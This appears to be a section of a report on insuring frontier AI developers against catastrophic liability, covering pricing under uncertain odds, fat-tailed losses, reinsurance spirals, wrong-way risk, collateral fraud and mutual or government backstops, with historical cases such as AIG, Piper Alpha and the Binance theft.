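### Whether to move the loss away from the developer

Nobody can do more to prevent an AI accident than the developer, which decides what to build, how to test it and when to release it. If insurance makes the developer drop the testing programme, the net cost to everyone together is $3m a year.

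If the law required $1 billion of security, the specialist would save a developer $60m a year compared with funding the security alone. That is far more than the cost of the lapse in care. Weaker care would cancel the saving only if it raised the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to about 7%.

A rich developer under no such requirement saves nothing by insuring, so insurance is a bad bargain if it makes the developer even slightly less careful. If the developer insures anyway, it should keep a deductible of at least $400m. Insurance can make the developer with $300m in assets more careful, provided the insurer can recognise and reward good testing.

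These sums leave out harm above the policy's limit. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, but he argues that the same precautions, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. That is true of some precautions, but an insurer that can lose at most $1 billion gains no more from preventing a pandemic than from preventing a $1 billion cyberattack, so it will send its inspectors to look for whichever is more likely.

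## Pricing cover when the loss distribution is unknown

An inspector may find that one developer tests its models better than another, but no inspector can say how often either will cause a $1 billion loss. The worked example uses a yearly chance of 1%, but the record of AI incidents is too short to rule out 0.2% or 5%. At 0.2%, the expected loss on the $1 billion cover is $2m a year, and at 5% it is $50m. With $4m for expenses and $16m for capital, the five-developer pool would need to charge between $22m and $70m, before adding any margin for error.

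The top of that range is probably too low. If each developer has a 5% chance of a loss in a given year, two or more will have losses in the same year about once every 44 years. A pool with $1 billion would run short that often, instead of once in 1,000 years. It would need $2 billion to be as safe as before, which would raise the price to $86m.

### Bad luck and wrong estimates

A pool can lose money because its members were unlucky or because the insurer misjudged the odds. Not knowing the true odds is called parameter uncertainty. Pooling reduces the effect of luck, but it cannot correct a mistake that affects the price of every policy.

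Take n policies that share an unknown yearly loss probability p and are otherwise independent. The variance of the average loss rate, the share of policies that suffer a loss in a year, is:

**variance = E[p(1 − p)] / n + Var(p)**

If the insurer knew p, the variance would be p(1 − p) / n. The first term is the average of this variance over the values p might take, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The second term, Var(p), measures how widely those values are spread and stays the same however many policies the insurer sells.

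Suppose an insurer thinks there are five chances in six that p is 0.2% and one chance in six that it is 5%. The average is still 1%.

| Policies in the pool | Standard deviation if p is known to be 1% | Standard deviation if p is 0.2% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

A reinsurer gains much less from pooling more of the same risk when the odds of a loss are unknown. The standard deviation of the loss rate then never falls below 1.8%, nearly twice the average loss rate, however many policies are in the pool. If the odds were known, a pool of 10,000 policies would have almost the same loss rate every year.

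In any single year, luck affects a pool of five more than the wrong estimate does, though the chance of two or more losses still rises from 0.10% to 0.38%. The error matters more over time because it repeats every year. If p is really 5% and the pool charges for 1%, over ten years it collects $500 million for claims and should expect to pay $2.5 billion. A hurricane insurer that charges the right price can rely on good years to offset bad ones, but an insurer that charges too little should expect its shortfall to grow the longer it operates.

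A global reinsurer is better placed because it can be wrong about AI without also being wrong about earthquakes, but it still has to choose a price. That price would be about $6m if p is 0.2% and $56m if p is 5%, using the earlier method for a reinsurer whose other business is unrelated to AI. Cheaper capital saves the reinsurer roughly $15m a year compared with the specialist, but expected losses differ by $48m between those two values of p, so a good estimate of p could be worth more than cheap capital.

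### Choosing a margin

*Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) describes three ways in which actuaries allow for uncertainty. They can add a percentage to the expected loss, add a multiple of the standard deviation, or raise the price until the chance of using up the insurer's reserves falls below a set limit. The actuarial literature gives little guidance on how large the first two additions should be. In the example, the standard deviation of p is 1.8 percentage points, or $18m on a $1 billion cover. Adding half of that would raise the price from $30m to $39m, but the theory gives no reason to choose half rather than a quarter or the whole.

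Doubt about the odds of loss can also increase the capital an insurer needs. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper published by the London School of Economics, models an insurer that must keep its chance of ruin low across a range of estimates. In general, a book of policies with vaguer odds requires at least as much capital as one with clearer odds.

Competition gives insurers another reason to add a margin. If three insurers estimate p at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the first quotes $25m and wins the business. If p is actually 1%, it has undercharged by $5m a year. The insurer that most underestimates the risk tends to win the customer, which is known as the winner's curse. Hogarth and Kunreuther note that a surcharge for vague odds protects against this.

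### When one loss can outweigh all the others

So far we have assumed that every loss is exactly $1 billion, but real losses vary in size, and that variation can be a bigger problem than how often losses occur. The worst of a thousand earthquakes can cost more than the other 999 combined, whereas the most expensive of a thousand car repairs adds little to the total bill. Losses like those from earthquakes are said to have a fat tail.

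A common model of fat tails is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

**chance that a loss exceeds x = (m / x)^a**

The tail is fatter when a is smaller. The average loss is a × m / (a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table shows the insurer's average payment per loss when m is $1 million.

| Value of a | $1 billion limit | $10 billion limit | No limit |
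|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| 1 | $7.9m | $10.2m | Infinite |
| 0.5 | $62m | $199m | Infinite |

The cost of any accident is finite, so when a loss distribution has an infinite mean, the expected loss depends on the maximum loss the modeller assumes, which might be the value of a company or the output of a country. A policy limit sets that maximum for the insurer, but the developer remains liable for anything above it.

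Past losses may be a poor guide to future ones even when a policy limit keeps the insurer's average payment finite. If a is 1, one loss in 1,000 exceeds $1 billion. An insurer with 100 recorded losses has about a 90% chance of having seen none that large, and it can only guess whether the biggest losses follow the same pattern as the small ones.

Nobody has shown that AI losses follow a Pareto distribution with any particular value of a. Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is thickening. In 2022, a typical bad incident was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. They also find that models' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. More serious harms now reach court, but there are too few lawsuits to determine the shape of the tail.

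Cyber insurers have decades more experience than AI insurers but still disagree about their worst case. Trout collected estimates ranging from about $24 billion of insured American losses to $1.1 trillion of economic losses over five years. Much of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things, and he thinks they might agree to within a factor of ten after adjusting for that. A tenfold gap could still mean an expected loss of $5m by one estimate and $50m by another.

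### How underwriters price vague odds

Several experiments have asked insurance professionals to price the same risk with clear and vague odds. For *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) sent questionnaires to underwriters at 190 American insurers and heard back from 43 companies. One scenario was an underground tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1m, an expected loss of $10,000. When experts agreed on both figures, the underwriters charged an average of $17,500. When experts disagreed widely about the chance of a leak, the average price rose 54% to $27,000. When both the chance and the cost were uncertain, as they are for AI liability, it was $32,300, 85% above the original $17,500.

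Reinsurers behaved similarly. Depending on the risk, they charged roughly 42% to 100% more when both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain. Only 9% of the reinsurance underwriters contacted gave usable answers, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some. The interviews suggested that reinsurers would usually cover an unfamiliar risk, or one experts disagreed on, at a higher price, but tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact. A frontier developer's insurer has good reason to suspect this, because the developer knows far more about its models than the insurer does.

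Vague odds raised actuaries' prices most for a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair. If the faults were independent, the median price roughly doubled. If one fault would break either every computer or none, it rose about ninefold, from about $1.22 per computer to about $11. A defect in a model used by thousands of businesses is closer to the second case. Hogarth and Kunreuther point out that standard economic theory predicts no increase in that case, because the warranty amounts to a single bet with an average 1% chance of loss. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, but the difference is very large.

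Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether insurers price cover differently when experts share an imprecise estimate than when they disagree. They asked 80 American insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, to price cover against fire, flood or hurricane damage costing $100,000 per house. In one version, two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of damage. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1% estimate, average premiums for one year of cover were 25% higher with the shared range and 30% higher when the firms disagreed. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant overall.

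The 25% increase is weaker evidence of caution than it appears. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that used the midpoint would charge 25% more than for a 1% risk, even if it had no dislike of vagueness. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this and still found an effect, but their manuscript gives the expected loss at the midpoint as $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250, so the check may have been too easy to pass. Median premiums rose by between 50% and 92.5%, which is more than using the midpoint would produce.

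None of these professionals was risking real money, and in practice several people work on a price before it is final. One actuary multiplied a $35,000 price by 1.25, labelling the multiplier "Conf factor", to get $43,750. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each added 25% without knowing about the others' additions, the final price would be nearly double the original.

### What insurers would charge for catastrophic AI cover

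Insurers suggested to Trout a rate of 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophic AI cover, well above what they usually charge for ordinary policies. The table applies each rate to a $1 billion limit. The last column is only a rough guide, because no insurer has offered that much AI cover and rates often change with the limit.

| Cover | Yearly price as a share of the limit | Cost of $1 billion at that rate |
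|---|---|---|
| Typical cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $0.5m to $5m |
| Typical technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $3m to $30m |
| The five-developer pool | 3% | $30m |
| Catastrophic AI | 6% to 10% | $60m to $100m |

The AI rates are at least 12 times the typical cyber rate, although very large and complex companies sometimes pay ten times the usual price for cyber cover. Trout's figures come from conversations held before December 2025, in which an insurer can name a high price without having studied the risk.

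The quotes reveal little about the odds insurers assume. An insurer that held the full limit as capital and put the chance of a loss at 1% would charge 9.4%, the same as a pool that held only a fifth of the limit and put the chance at 7.4%. A high price might reflect fear of frequent losses, a lack of other AI customers to pool with, or a margin for ignorance.

Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500m, and a higher price would not necessarily fix that. At a 10% premium, an insurer collects $100m for risking $1 billion. Raising the premium to 15% adds $50m, which makes little difference if losing $1 billion would ruin the insurer. Insurers that suspect the developer is hiding something may also take its willingness to pay 15% as a warning.

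### Cyberattacks, pandemics, reactors and terrorism

Insurers have priced rare disasters with little data. Trout examines four cases, partly by looking at loss ratios, which are claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little.

In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion but did not raise premiums much. Trout concludes that insurers price cyber risk well in total, if not for each customer. But Merck's $1.4 billion NotPetya claim was on property policies, so the cyber loss ratio left out a large part of the damage. Trout also blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021, but Schwarcz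 and Wolff date the jump in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic began. Insurers' profits also depended on excluding many of the worst scenarios from cover.

Life insurers had studied past epidemics and held capital against another, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income fared worse. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

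**Nuclear accidents.** A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years. An official American report from 1975 had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. This is Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a disaster with almost no claims to go on. But premiums also include a margin for doubt, so the 1981 study may have overestimated how often insurers expected an accident. Insurers also limited their exposure, and after inflation the most that the American nuclear pool will pay has barely grown since 1957.

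Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of terrorism cover.

Trout explains the pattern by separating known unknowns, which are risks that insurers recognise but cannot measure well, such as a reactor meltdown, from unknown unknowns, which they have not considered at all, such as months of lockdown. He finds that insurers handle known unknowns competently and unknown unknowns disastrously, although governments and markets also failed to foresee the unknown unknowns.

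Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, and life insurers were modelling pandemics while property insurers ignored them. In both cases, the industry knew of the danger but had not worked out which policies would have to pay for it or how much. Silent AI cover has the same problem. Insurers may also recognise a risk and decline to cover it. In the 1990s, they worried that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and responded largely by excluding those losses.

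Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government ask insurers each year to estimate the cost of a hypothetical AI disaster, as it already does for terrorist attacks under its terrorism insurance programme. In one terrorism exercise, the estimated cost of an attack on nuclear plants was more than $240 billion. The AI estimates could show which policies would have to pay and roughly how much, but not how likely such a disaster is.

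### Berliner's tests of insurability

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable. The table applies them to the $1 billion cover for a frontier developer.

| Criterion | Does the cover meet it? |
|---|---|
| Losses are random, independent and predictable | No. The odds are unknown and developers share weaknesses |
| The insurer can survive the largest possible loss | Yes, if it is large enough to pay $1 billion |
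| The average loss is moderate | No. A typical claim could use the whole limit |
| Losses are frequent enough to learn from | No. Five developers might have one in 20 years |
| The insurer knows enough about the customer | Only with close inspection |
| The premium satisfies the insurer and the customer can afford it | For rich developers, yes |
| The customer finds the limit acceptable | Doubtful, since losses could be far larger |
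| Cover is consistent with public policy | Mostly, except for deliberate harm |
| The law permits the cover | Yes, though the law on liability is unsettled |

The cover fails three tests outright, all concerning the statistics of the loss. Small policies for businesses that use AI do better because they have many customers and most losses are modest.

Insurers can sometimes cover a risk that fails some of these tests. Nuclear liability also involves few customers, rare losses and very large claims, and insurers have covered it profitably for decades. Trout, citing Berliner's work, calls insurability highly subjective and dependent on an insurer's appetite for risk. The criteria are more useful for deciding what to change than for deciding whether a risk is insurable. A lower limit helps with the second and third criteria, and inspection helps with the fifth, but no change to the contract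 can produce a long record of independent losses.

Trout also cites a similar list from American insurance regulators. It says a loss should have a definite time, place, amount and cause, which Berliner's list does not state as a separate requirement. For AI losses, the cause may be the hardest of these to establish.

### Did AI cause the Binance theft?

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company blamed fake job interviews and the misuse of one of its own AI tools (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, 2026). According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an engineer downloaded a malicious file disguised as a coding test, and the attackers then moved between developers' computers until they reached the service that approves transfers. Binance's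 report does not establish that an AI system planned or carried out the theft.

Other accounts of the Binance hack give AI a larger or smaller role. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to staff writing software by describing what they wanted to AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

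A different insurer could bear the loss under each account. If this was an ordinary theft that happened to involve an AI tool, a crime or cyber policy might cover it. But if the policy excluded any loss arising from the use of AI, the insurer could cite the tool and refuse to pay. If faulty AI-written code let the thieves in, Binance might try to recover money from the company whose model wrote the code.

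The classification also affects future prices. If an insurer has records of 100 AI incidents that cost $2m each on average, adding the Binance theft would raise the average to about $64m, while counting it as an ordinary cyberattack would leave the average unchanged. The size of the loss is also unsettled, because Binance may recover some of the roughly $2.85bn in assets that it had reported by early November as frozen or intercepted.

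A specialist that covers only developers' liability can avoid part of this problem. It pays when a court holds the developer responsible or the parties settle, so it does not need its own theory of what caused the loss. But a ruling or settlement may take years, and the specialist has to set many renewal prices in the meantime.

### Selling cover without knowing the odds

Insurers can sell a policy without knowing the exact odds of a loss. They can cap the payout, offer cover for one year at a time and change the price as they learn. Cyber insurance grew this way, starting with small limits and many exclusions.

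Insurers can reprice quickly. The insurer in the earlier example gives five chances in six that each developer's annual probability of a loss is 0.2%, and one in six that it is 5%. After a year in which none of the five developers has a loss, it should lower its average estimate from 1% to about 0.85%, and the price from $30m to $28.5m. If exactly one has a loss, it should raise the estimate to about 4.1% and the price to about $61m. The insurer would therefore probably correct a serious underestimate after the first claim, though that claim could cost $1 billion.

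A one-year policy limits the insurer's exposure only if claims cannot arrive after the year ends. Many American liability policies in the mid-twentieth century covered any harm that began during the policy year, no matter when the victim sued, and insurers were still paying asbestos claims decades later. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. It suits a fast-changing technology better, but it can leave the developer without cover for harm that appears after the policy ends.

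Short contracts also leave much of the uncertainty with the developer. It has insured this year's loss, but not the risk of a $61m premium next year if its models turn out to be more dangerous than anybody thought. A ten-year policy at a fixed price would cover both, but the insurer would again risk $2.5 billion of claims against $500m of premiums.

The developer does not know the odds either, and it still faces that uncertainty if it refuses insurance. A rich developer that keeps the risk has an expected cost of between $2m and $50m a year. It may have better evidence than the insurer, but it also has incentives to be optimistic. Unlike the insurer, it never has to set a price, so its estimate can be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing.

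The developer and the specialist face the same unknown loss probability, p, so it largely cancels out when we compare their costs. If the law does not require the developer to hold capital, using the specialist costs at least $20m more than keeping the risk, whether p is 0.2% or 5%. If the law requires $1 billion of security, the developer would pay $82m to fund it alone if p is 0.2% and $130m if p is 5%. Using the specialist would be $60m cheaper at 0.2%, and $44m cheaper at 5% even if the specialist doubles its capital.

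The insurer charges a margin for doubt that the developer can ignore, so the margin does not cancel out. An 85% markup on the $10m expected loss, like the one underwriters applied to the leaking tank, would add $8.5m and leave most of the saving available under a legal requirement. A price about nine times the expected loss, like the one actuaries gave for the all-or-nothing warranty, would add about $81m and eliminate that saving.

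## What happens when the specialist cannot pay

Even a carefully priced policy protects a developer only up to what the insurer can pay. A developer that insures the $1 billion loss trades the risk of that loss for the risk that the pool defaults. If all five members suffered a full loss in the same year, the pool would pay $200 million towards each developer's damages, or 20 cents on the dollar, ignoring premiums.

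It might not share the money equally, either. Lawsuits finish at different times. If the first group of victims collected $1 billion before the other four had proved their losses, those four could get nothing from the pool.

### Who bears the missing $800m

Under an ordinary liability policy, the developer still owes whatever its insurer fails to pay. A law could instead make the insurer solely liable, so that victims could sue it but not the developer. The choice matters most when the developer has enough money to cover the shortfall.

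| Who is liable | Pool pays | Developer pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich developer stays liable | $200m | $800m | $0 |
| Developer with $300m stays liable | $200m | $300m | $500m |
| Only the insurer is liable | $200m | $0 | $800m |

American state guaranty funds would cover little of the shortfall. They typically pay no more than a few hundred thousand dollars per claim, and they exclude many specialist insurers. If the developer could have paid the whole $1 billion itself, a law that moved liability to the pool would therefore leave victims worse off than if there had been no insurance.

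### When reinsurers insure one another

A specialist can look stronger than it is if it has bought reinsurance from companies that cover the same events. In the late 1980s, many insurers at Lloyd's and elsewhere in London sold excess-of-loss cover to one another. In what the market called the spiral, a reinsurer that passed on a claim could receive part of it back under a contract it had sold, then pass that part on again, until somebody's cover ran out.

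In *Insurance Spirals and the London Market*, Bain imagines 200 equal insurers that cover an oil rig for $1.2 billion, or $6m each. Each keeps the first $1m of its share and reinsures the rest, mostly with others in the group. Outside reinsurers cover only part of the lowest layers and can lose no more than $100m in total. Fifty of the insurers buy $5m of reinsurance, which looks like enough for a $6m share. The other 150 buy $10m.

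| Damage to the rig | Total claims | Loss for each of the 50 | Loss for each of the 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $200m | $1m | $1m |
| $300m | $600m | $1m | $1m |
| $550m | $2,300m | $6m | $1m |
| $1,200m | $2,950m | $9.25m | $4.25m |

An insurer that promised $6m of cover and meant to keep $1m of the risk can lose $9.25m, because it has also reinsured other insurers. When the damage rises from $300m to $301m, total claims more than double, to $1.3 billion.

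A real case is the Piper Alpha oil platform, which exploded in the North Sea in 1988. CMS Law-Now's *Oil on troubled waters* (2004) puts the original insurers' loss at about $1.5 billion and the resulting loss among reinsurers of reinsurers at an estimated $15 billion. Most of the larger figure is the same money counted several times as reinsurers passed the loss to one another, but this process determined who finally paid. Lloyd's bore an estimated 55% of the Piper Alpha loss. Bain cites an estimate that certain groups of Lloyd's investors lost £3.5 billion on reinsuring other reinsurers from 1989 to 1992. They were also unlucky, since an actuary put the chance of catastrophes as bad as those of 1989 at 1 in 125.

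Some underwriters treated the highest layers of cover as almost free of risk and charged very little for them. Others who understood the spiral could accept a low layer, pass the risk on through a high one for less than they had received, and keep the difference. This was reinsurance arbitrage, but the profit came entirely from other underwriters' mistakes.

Bell, in a 2014 legal thesis, describes spirals as a side effect of excess-of-loss reinsurance and thinks new ones could develop. AI cover would be excess of loss, and few companies would be willing to sell it. If the five developers each founded a captive and the captives reinsured one another, a shared event would send the same claims around the group. Bain proposes making every buyer keep a share of each claim it passes on, so the claims shrink each time they go round.

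### Wrong-way risk

An insurer is especially dangerous to rely on if the event that triggers a claim also damages its investments or its other business. This is called wrong-way risk. mallowstreet's *PRA reveals growing concerns over funded reinsurance* reports that Charlotte Gerken, of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, raised it as a problem with offshore deals in which a reinsurer and its collateral could get into trouble together. A simple formula gives its cost to the buyer:

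**expected unpaid claims = chance of a claim × chance of default if there is a claim × share left unpaid × limit**

A reinsurer might have a 0.5% chance of failing in any year and leave 60% of its debts unpaid if it did. If its failure were unrelated to AI disasters, a developer with the $1 billion cover would expect to lose $30,000 a year to default. If one AI disaster in five would bring the reinsurer down, the expected loss would be $1.2 million a year, or 40 times as much. The developer needs to know how likely an AI disaster is to bring the reinsurer down, but a credit rating is mainly a guide to the reinsurer's overall chance of failing.

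AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, nearly failed in 2008 because of wrong-way risk. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond defaults, on $78 billion of securities built largely from property loans. Meanwhile, its life insurers lent out their bonds for cash and invested most of it in mortgage-backed and similar securities. When the property market fell, AIG owed more on the swaps and had less to pay with. McDonald and Paulson (2014), in *AIG in Hindsight*, put the losses at $33.9 billion on the swaps by September 16, 2008, and at least $21 billion on the lending programme. AIG had designed the swaps so that its model showed a 99.85% chance of no loss, even in a recession as bad as the worst since the Second World War.

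AIG had an AAA rating when it began selling these contracts, which let it sell them without posting collateral, according to *AIG Remains in TARP*, a report by SIGTARP, the watchdog for the government's bailout fund. Many contracts required collateral later if the insured securities lost enough value or the rating agencies downgraded AIG. This protected buyers only if AIG could find cash when it was weakest. The three main agencies all downgraded AIG on Monday, September 15, and buyers' demands for collateral were $8.6 billion higher than on the Friday before.

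By then AIG had posted $22.4 billion, which left the buyers exposed for the other $11.5 billion. McDonald and Paulson calculate that none of the largest buyers would have lost more than 10% of its capital if AIG had defaulted, though they leave out the damage from banks selling assets in a hurry. The American government rescued AIG, and the buyers lost nothing. Taxpayers eventually got their money back, but they had carried a risk that the banks had paid AIG to take.

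### A cyberattack and a fall in technology shares

An AI disaster could combine claims and investment losses in the same way. In a hypothetical case, an attack spreads through a tool shared by AI agents at thousands of companies. A global reinsurer with $20 billion of capital has sold one developer the $1 billion cover and must pay in full. It also owes $5 billion on cyber and lost-income policies, and it loses $2 billion on its investments as frightened investors sell technology shares. Its losses total $8 billion, of which only $1 billion comes from the contract it priced as AI risk.

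This reinsurer can still pay, because it has $12 billion left. But if the pool had put $400m of its $1 billion into technology shares and they halved in value, it could pay only 80 cents on the dollar for a single claim, and 16 cents if all five members claimed. A developer's own wealth would probably fall at the same time, so the rich developer in the earlier table might no longer have $800m to spare.

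The shares could also fall before any accident. Trout and colleagues warn that disappointing returns or new regulation could set off a crash. Holding government debt would protect the pool's investments, but the pool would find it harder to avoid relying on reinsurers, banks or members whose finances rise and fall with the AI industry.

### What collateral costs

The most direct safeguard is to make the insurer put money for each policyholder in a trust that nobody else can claim from. Catastrophe bonds work this way. Full collateral for the $1 billion cover puts $1 billion in the trust and brings the price back to $94m, the same as for a developer insured alone.

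The pool is cheap because the same money backs its promises to all five members, whereas a trust would set money aside for only one. Splitting the existing $1 billion into five trusts of $200 million would even make the pool less reliable, because a developer that was the only one with a claim could no longer use the other members' shares.

| Security behind the five policies | Yearly price for each | Paid on one claim | Paid on each of two | Paid on each of five |
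|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, shared | $30m | $1,000m | $500m | $200m |
| $1 billion, in five trusts | $30m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| $2 billion, shared | $46m | $1,000m | $1,000m | $400m |
| $5 billion, in five trusts | $94m | $1,000m | $1,000m | $1,000m |

A bank's letter of credit looks much cheaper. At a 1% fee, a $1 billion letter would add $10m to the pool's price, bringing it to $40m. The bank would then owe whatever the pool could not pay, up to $4 billion if all five developers claimed. If the yearly chance of all five claiming were 0.3%, the bank would expect to lose $12m a year on these events and collect $50m in fees. At a 1% chance, it would expect to lose $40m. A bank with plenty of unrelated business might accept those terms, but it would need to estimate the same unknown odds as the insurer.

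The letter of credit also has to be genuine. Vesttoo, an Israeli start-up, arranged for investors to back reinsurance with letters of credit instead of cash. It closed 65 deals with $3.9 billion of collateral, according to the *Debtors' First Interim Report* (2023), which the company filed in court after going bankrupt. Nearly all the letters appear to have been fraudulent, including $2.81 billion in the name of China Construction Bank.

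Vesttoo's investigators concluded that its chief executive had made some of the documents by pasting together bank logos and signatures. When an auditor wanted to confirm a letter from Santander, the chief executive invented a Santander employee called Alex Garcia and set up a Madrid telephone number that forwarded calls to his own mobile. An employee of the counterparty later reported that he had reached Garcia. The investigators' report is not neutral, because Vesttoo was preparing to sue the people it blamed, but according to the report the banks also disowned the vast majority of the letters.

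One investor had supposedly provided $3.1 billion of the collateral. Vesttoo's recorded payments to it totaled $7.88 million, about 0.25% of that sum. Payments this small warranted a closer look at the investor, even though it might also have expected a share of the premiums. Vesttoo's finance chief called for a closer look and described the problem as "existential".

Vesttoo's creditors claimed $4.8 billion, of which about $2.8 billion was allowable. Unsecured creditors could expect to share $77m to $88m, or about three cents per allowable dollar, according to Artemis' *Vesttoo creditors bankruptcy plan goes to vote recoveries could be sub 100m*. Clark Hill's *The Vesttoo Aftermath* (2026) reports that a trust for the creditors is suing brokers and banks, and advises insurers to confirm every letter of credit through the bank's approved channels. A developer should not rely on a telephone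 number that came with the letter.

### Cheaper safeguards

In life reinsurance, the buyer can keep the assets under an arrangement called funds withheld. This would do little for a rare disaster, because a $30m premium covers only 3% of a $1 billion claim. The withheld assets can also carry wrong-way risk if they include loans to the reinsurer's own affiliates. American insurers must now disclose the extent of such lending, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

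Limits on exposure to any one reinsurer protect against fraud and mismanagement. A developer that bought $100m of cover from each of ten reinsurers would be only $100m short if one failed. Willkie's *PRA Publishes Final Supervisory Statement on Funded Reinsurance* (2024) explains that Britain's limits are meant to stop any one failure from threatening an insurer's business model. PRA (2026), a draft statement from the regulator, discusses how to estimate the chance and cost of a default. But ten reinsurers give much less protection if they all cover the same cyberattack or have reinsured one another. The developer would also get its liability back just after an accident, when replacement cover would be very hard to find.

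### Which savings survive

If the buyer insists on equally good security, the reinsurer has to put back the $120m of capital that lighter capital rules spared it, which eliminates the $9.6m yearly saving. Paying every member in full after a shared event would also use up the five-developer pool's $64m saving.

Pooling AI risks with unrelated ones still saves money. If the reinsurer with $20 billion sold all five policies and raised another $2 billion to support them, each policy would cost $46m, the same as in a pool with $2 billion. If all five developers claimed, the pool would pay 40 cents on the dollar, while the reinsurer could pay the full $5 billion and have $17 billion left for its hurricanes and earthquakes, unless the AI disaster had caused heavy losses elsewhere in its business. A developer that would otherwise have to fund $1 billion of security alone, at $90m a year, would save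 $44m a year.

That saving depends on the developer accepting the reinsurer's general promise to pay. If a law required the reinsurer to put the full $1 billion in a trust for each developer, the cover would cost $94m, which is $4m more than it would cost the developer to fund its own security.

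## Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

A separate $1 billion trust for each developer is expensive because investors have to provide the money before anyone knows whether there will be a loss. A mutual can collect much of the money from its members after a loss, and a government can tax or borrow after one. A catastrophe bond still requires the full sum in advance, but its investors may accept a lower return than an insurer's shareholders.

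### How shipowners share their liabilities

Shipowners have shared liabilities through mutuals since 1855. Ordinary marine policies then paid for only three-quarters of the damage a ship did to another in a collision, and new laws had exposed owners to claims for deaths and injuries. Owners formed protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which cover their members' liabilities to third parties. The main clubs now insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

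A club charges its members at the start of the year. If claims are higher than expected, it can charge them again for the same year, which is known as a supplementary call. No single club could pay for a huge oil spill, so about a dozen clubs share large claims. The figures for the 2026/27 arrangement come from the UK P&I Club and from Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025).

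| Part of one claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10m | The shipowner's own club |
| $10m to $100m | All the clubs together |
| $100m to $2.35bn | Mainly reinsurers, in three layers |
| $2.35bn to $3.35bn | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" contract |
| Above $3.35bn | Shipowners in every club, up to a limit for each ship |

The clubs also own a captive in Bermuda, called Hydra, which keeps part of the risk.

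In March 2024 the container ship Dali knocked down a bridge in Baltimore and killed six people. *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the resulting $2.8bn claim has exhausted the clubs' main reinsurance. Figures from the International Group of P&I Clubs show that this reinsurance stopped at $2.1bn in 2024, with $1bn of overspill cover above it. The overspill cover would therefore pay the last $700m. The ship's own club keeps only $10m, less than 0.4% of the claim.

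The clubs had bought too little ordinary reinsurance for a loss of this size, but they had another layer above it and could charge shipowners for losses beyond that layer. Members pay for a wrong estimate later, through calls or higher premiums. Rosanes reports that nobody yet knows what the higher layers will cost in 2027. The broker Tysers also predicted that the rising cost of major casualties would raise the clubs' premiums, according to The Maritime Executive's *Though Balance Sheets are Strong, P&I Clubs Face Risk From Major Casualties*.

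### A charge on every reactor

American nuclear operators share losses because the law requires them to. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits their liability to the public after an accident, and in return they must guarantee payment up to that limit.

The first layer is $500m of private insurance for each site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1m a year, or 0.22% of the limit. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurers that sells the cover, treats the $500m as a single limit for the site's whole life.

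Operators fund the second layer only after an accident that costs more than $500m. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that they then owe an equal share of the excess for each large reactor, up to about $158m per reactor, or $15bn across all 95. A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum per reactor to about $166m and the total for both layers to $16.3bn.

No operator has to pay more than $24.7m per reactor in any one year, so operators could take more than six years to pay the full charge, and victims might have to wait as long. A federal court must approve a plan for dividing the money before payouts exceed 15% of it, which should stop the first victims to sue from taking everything.

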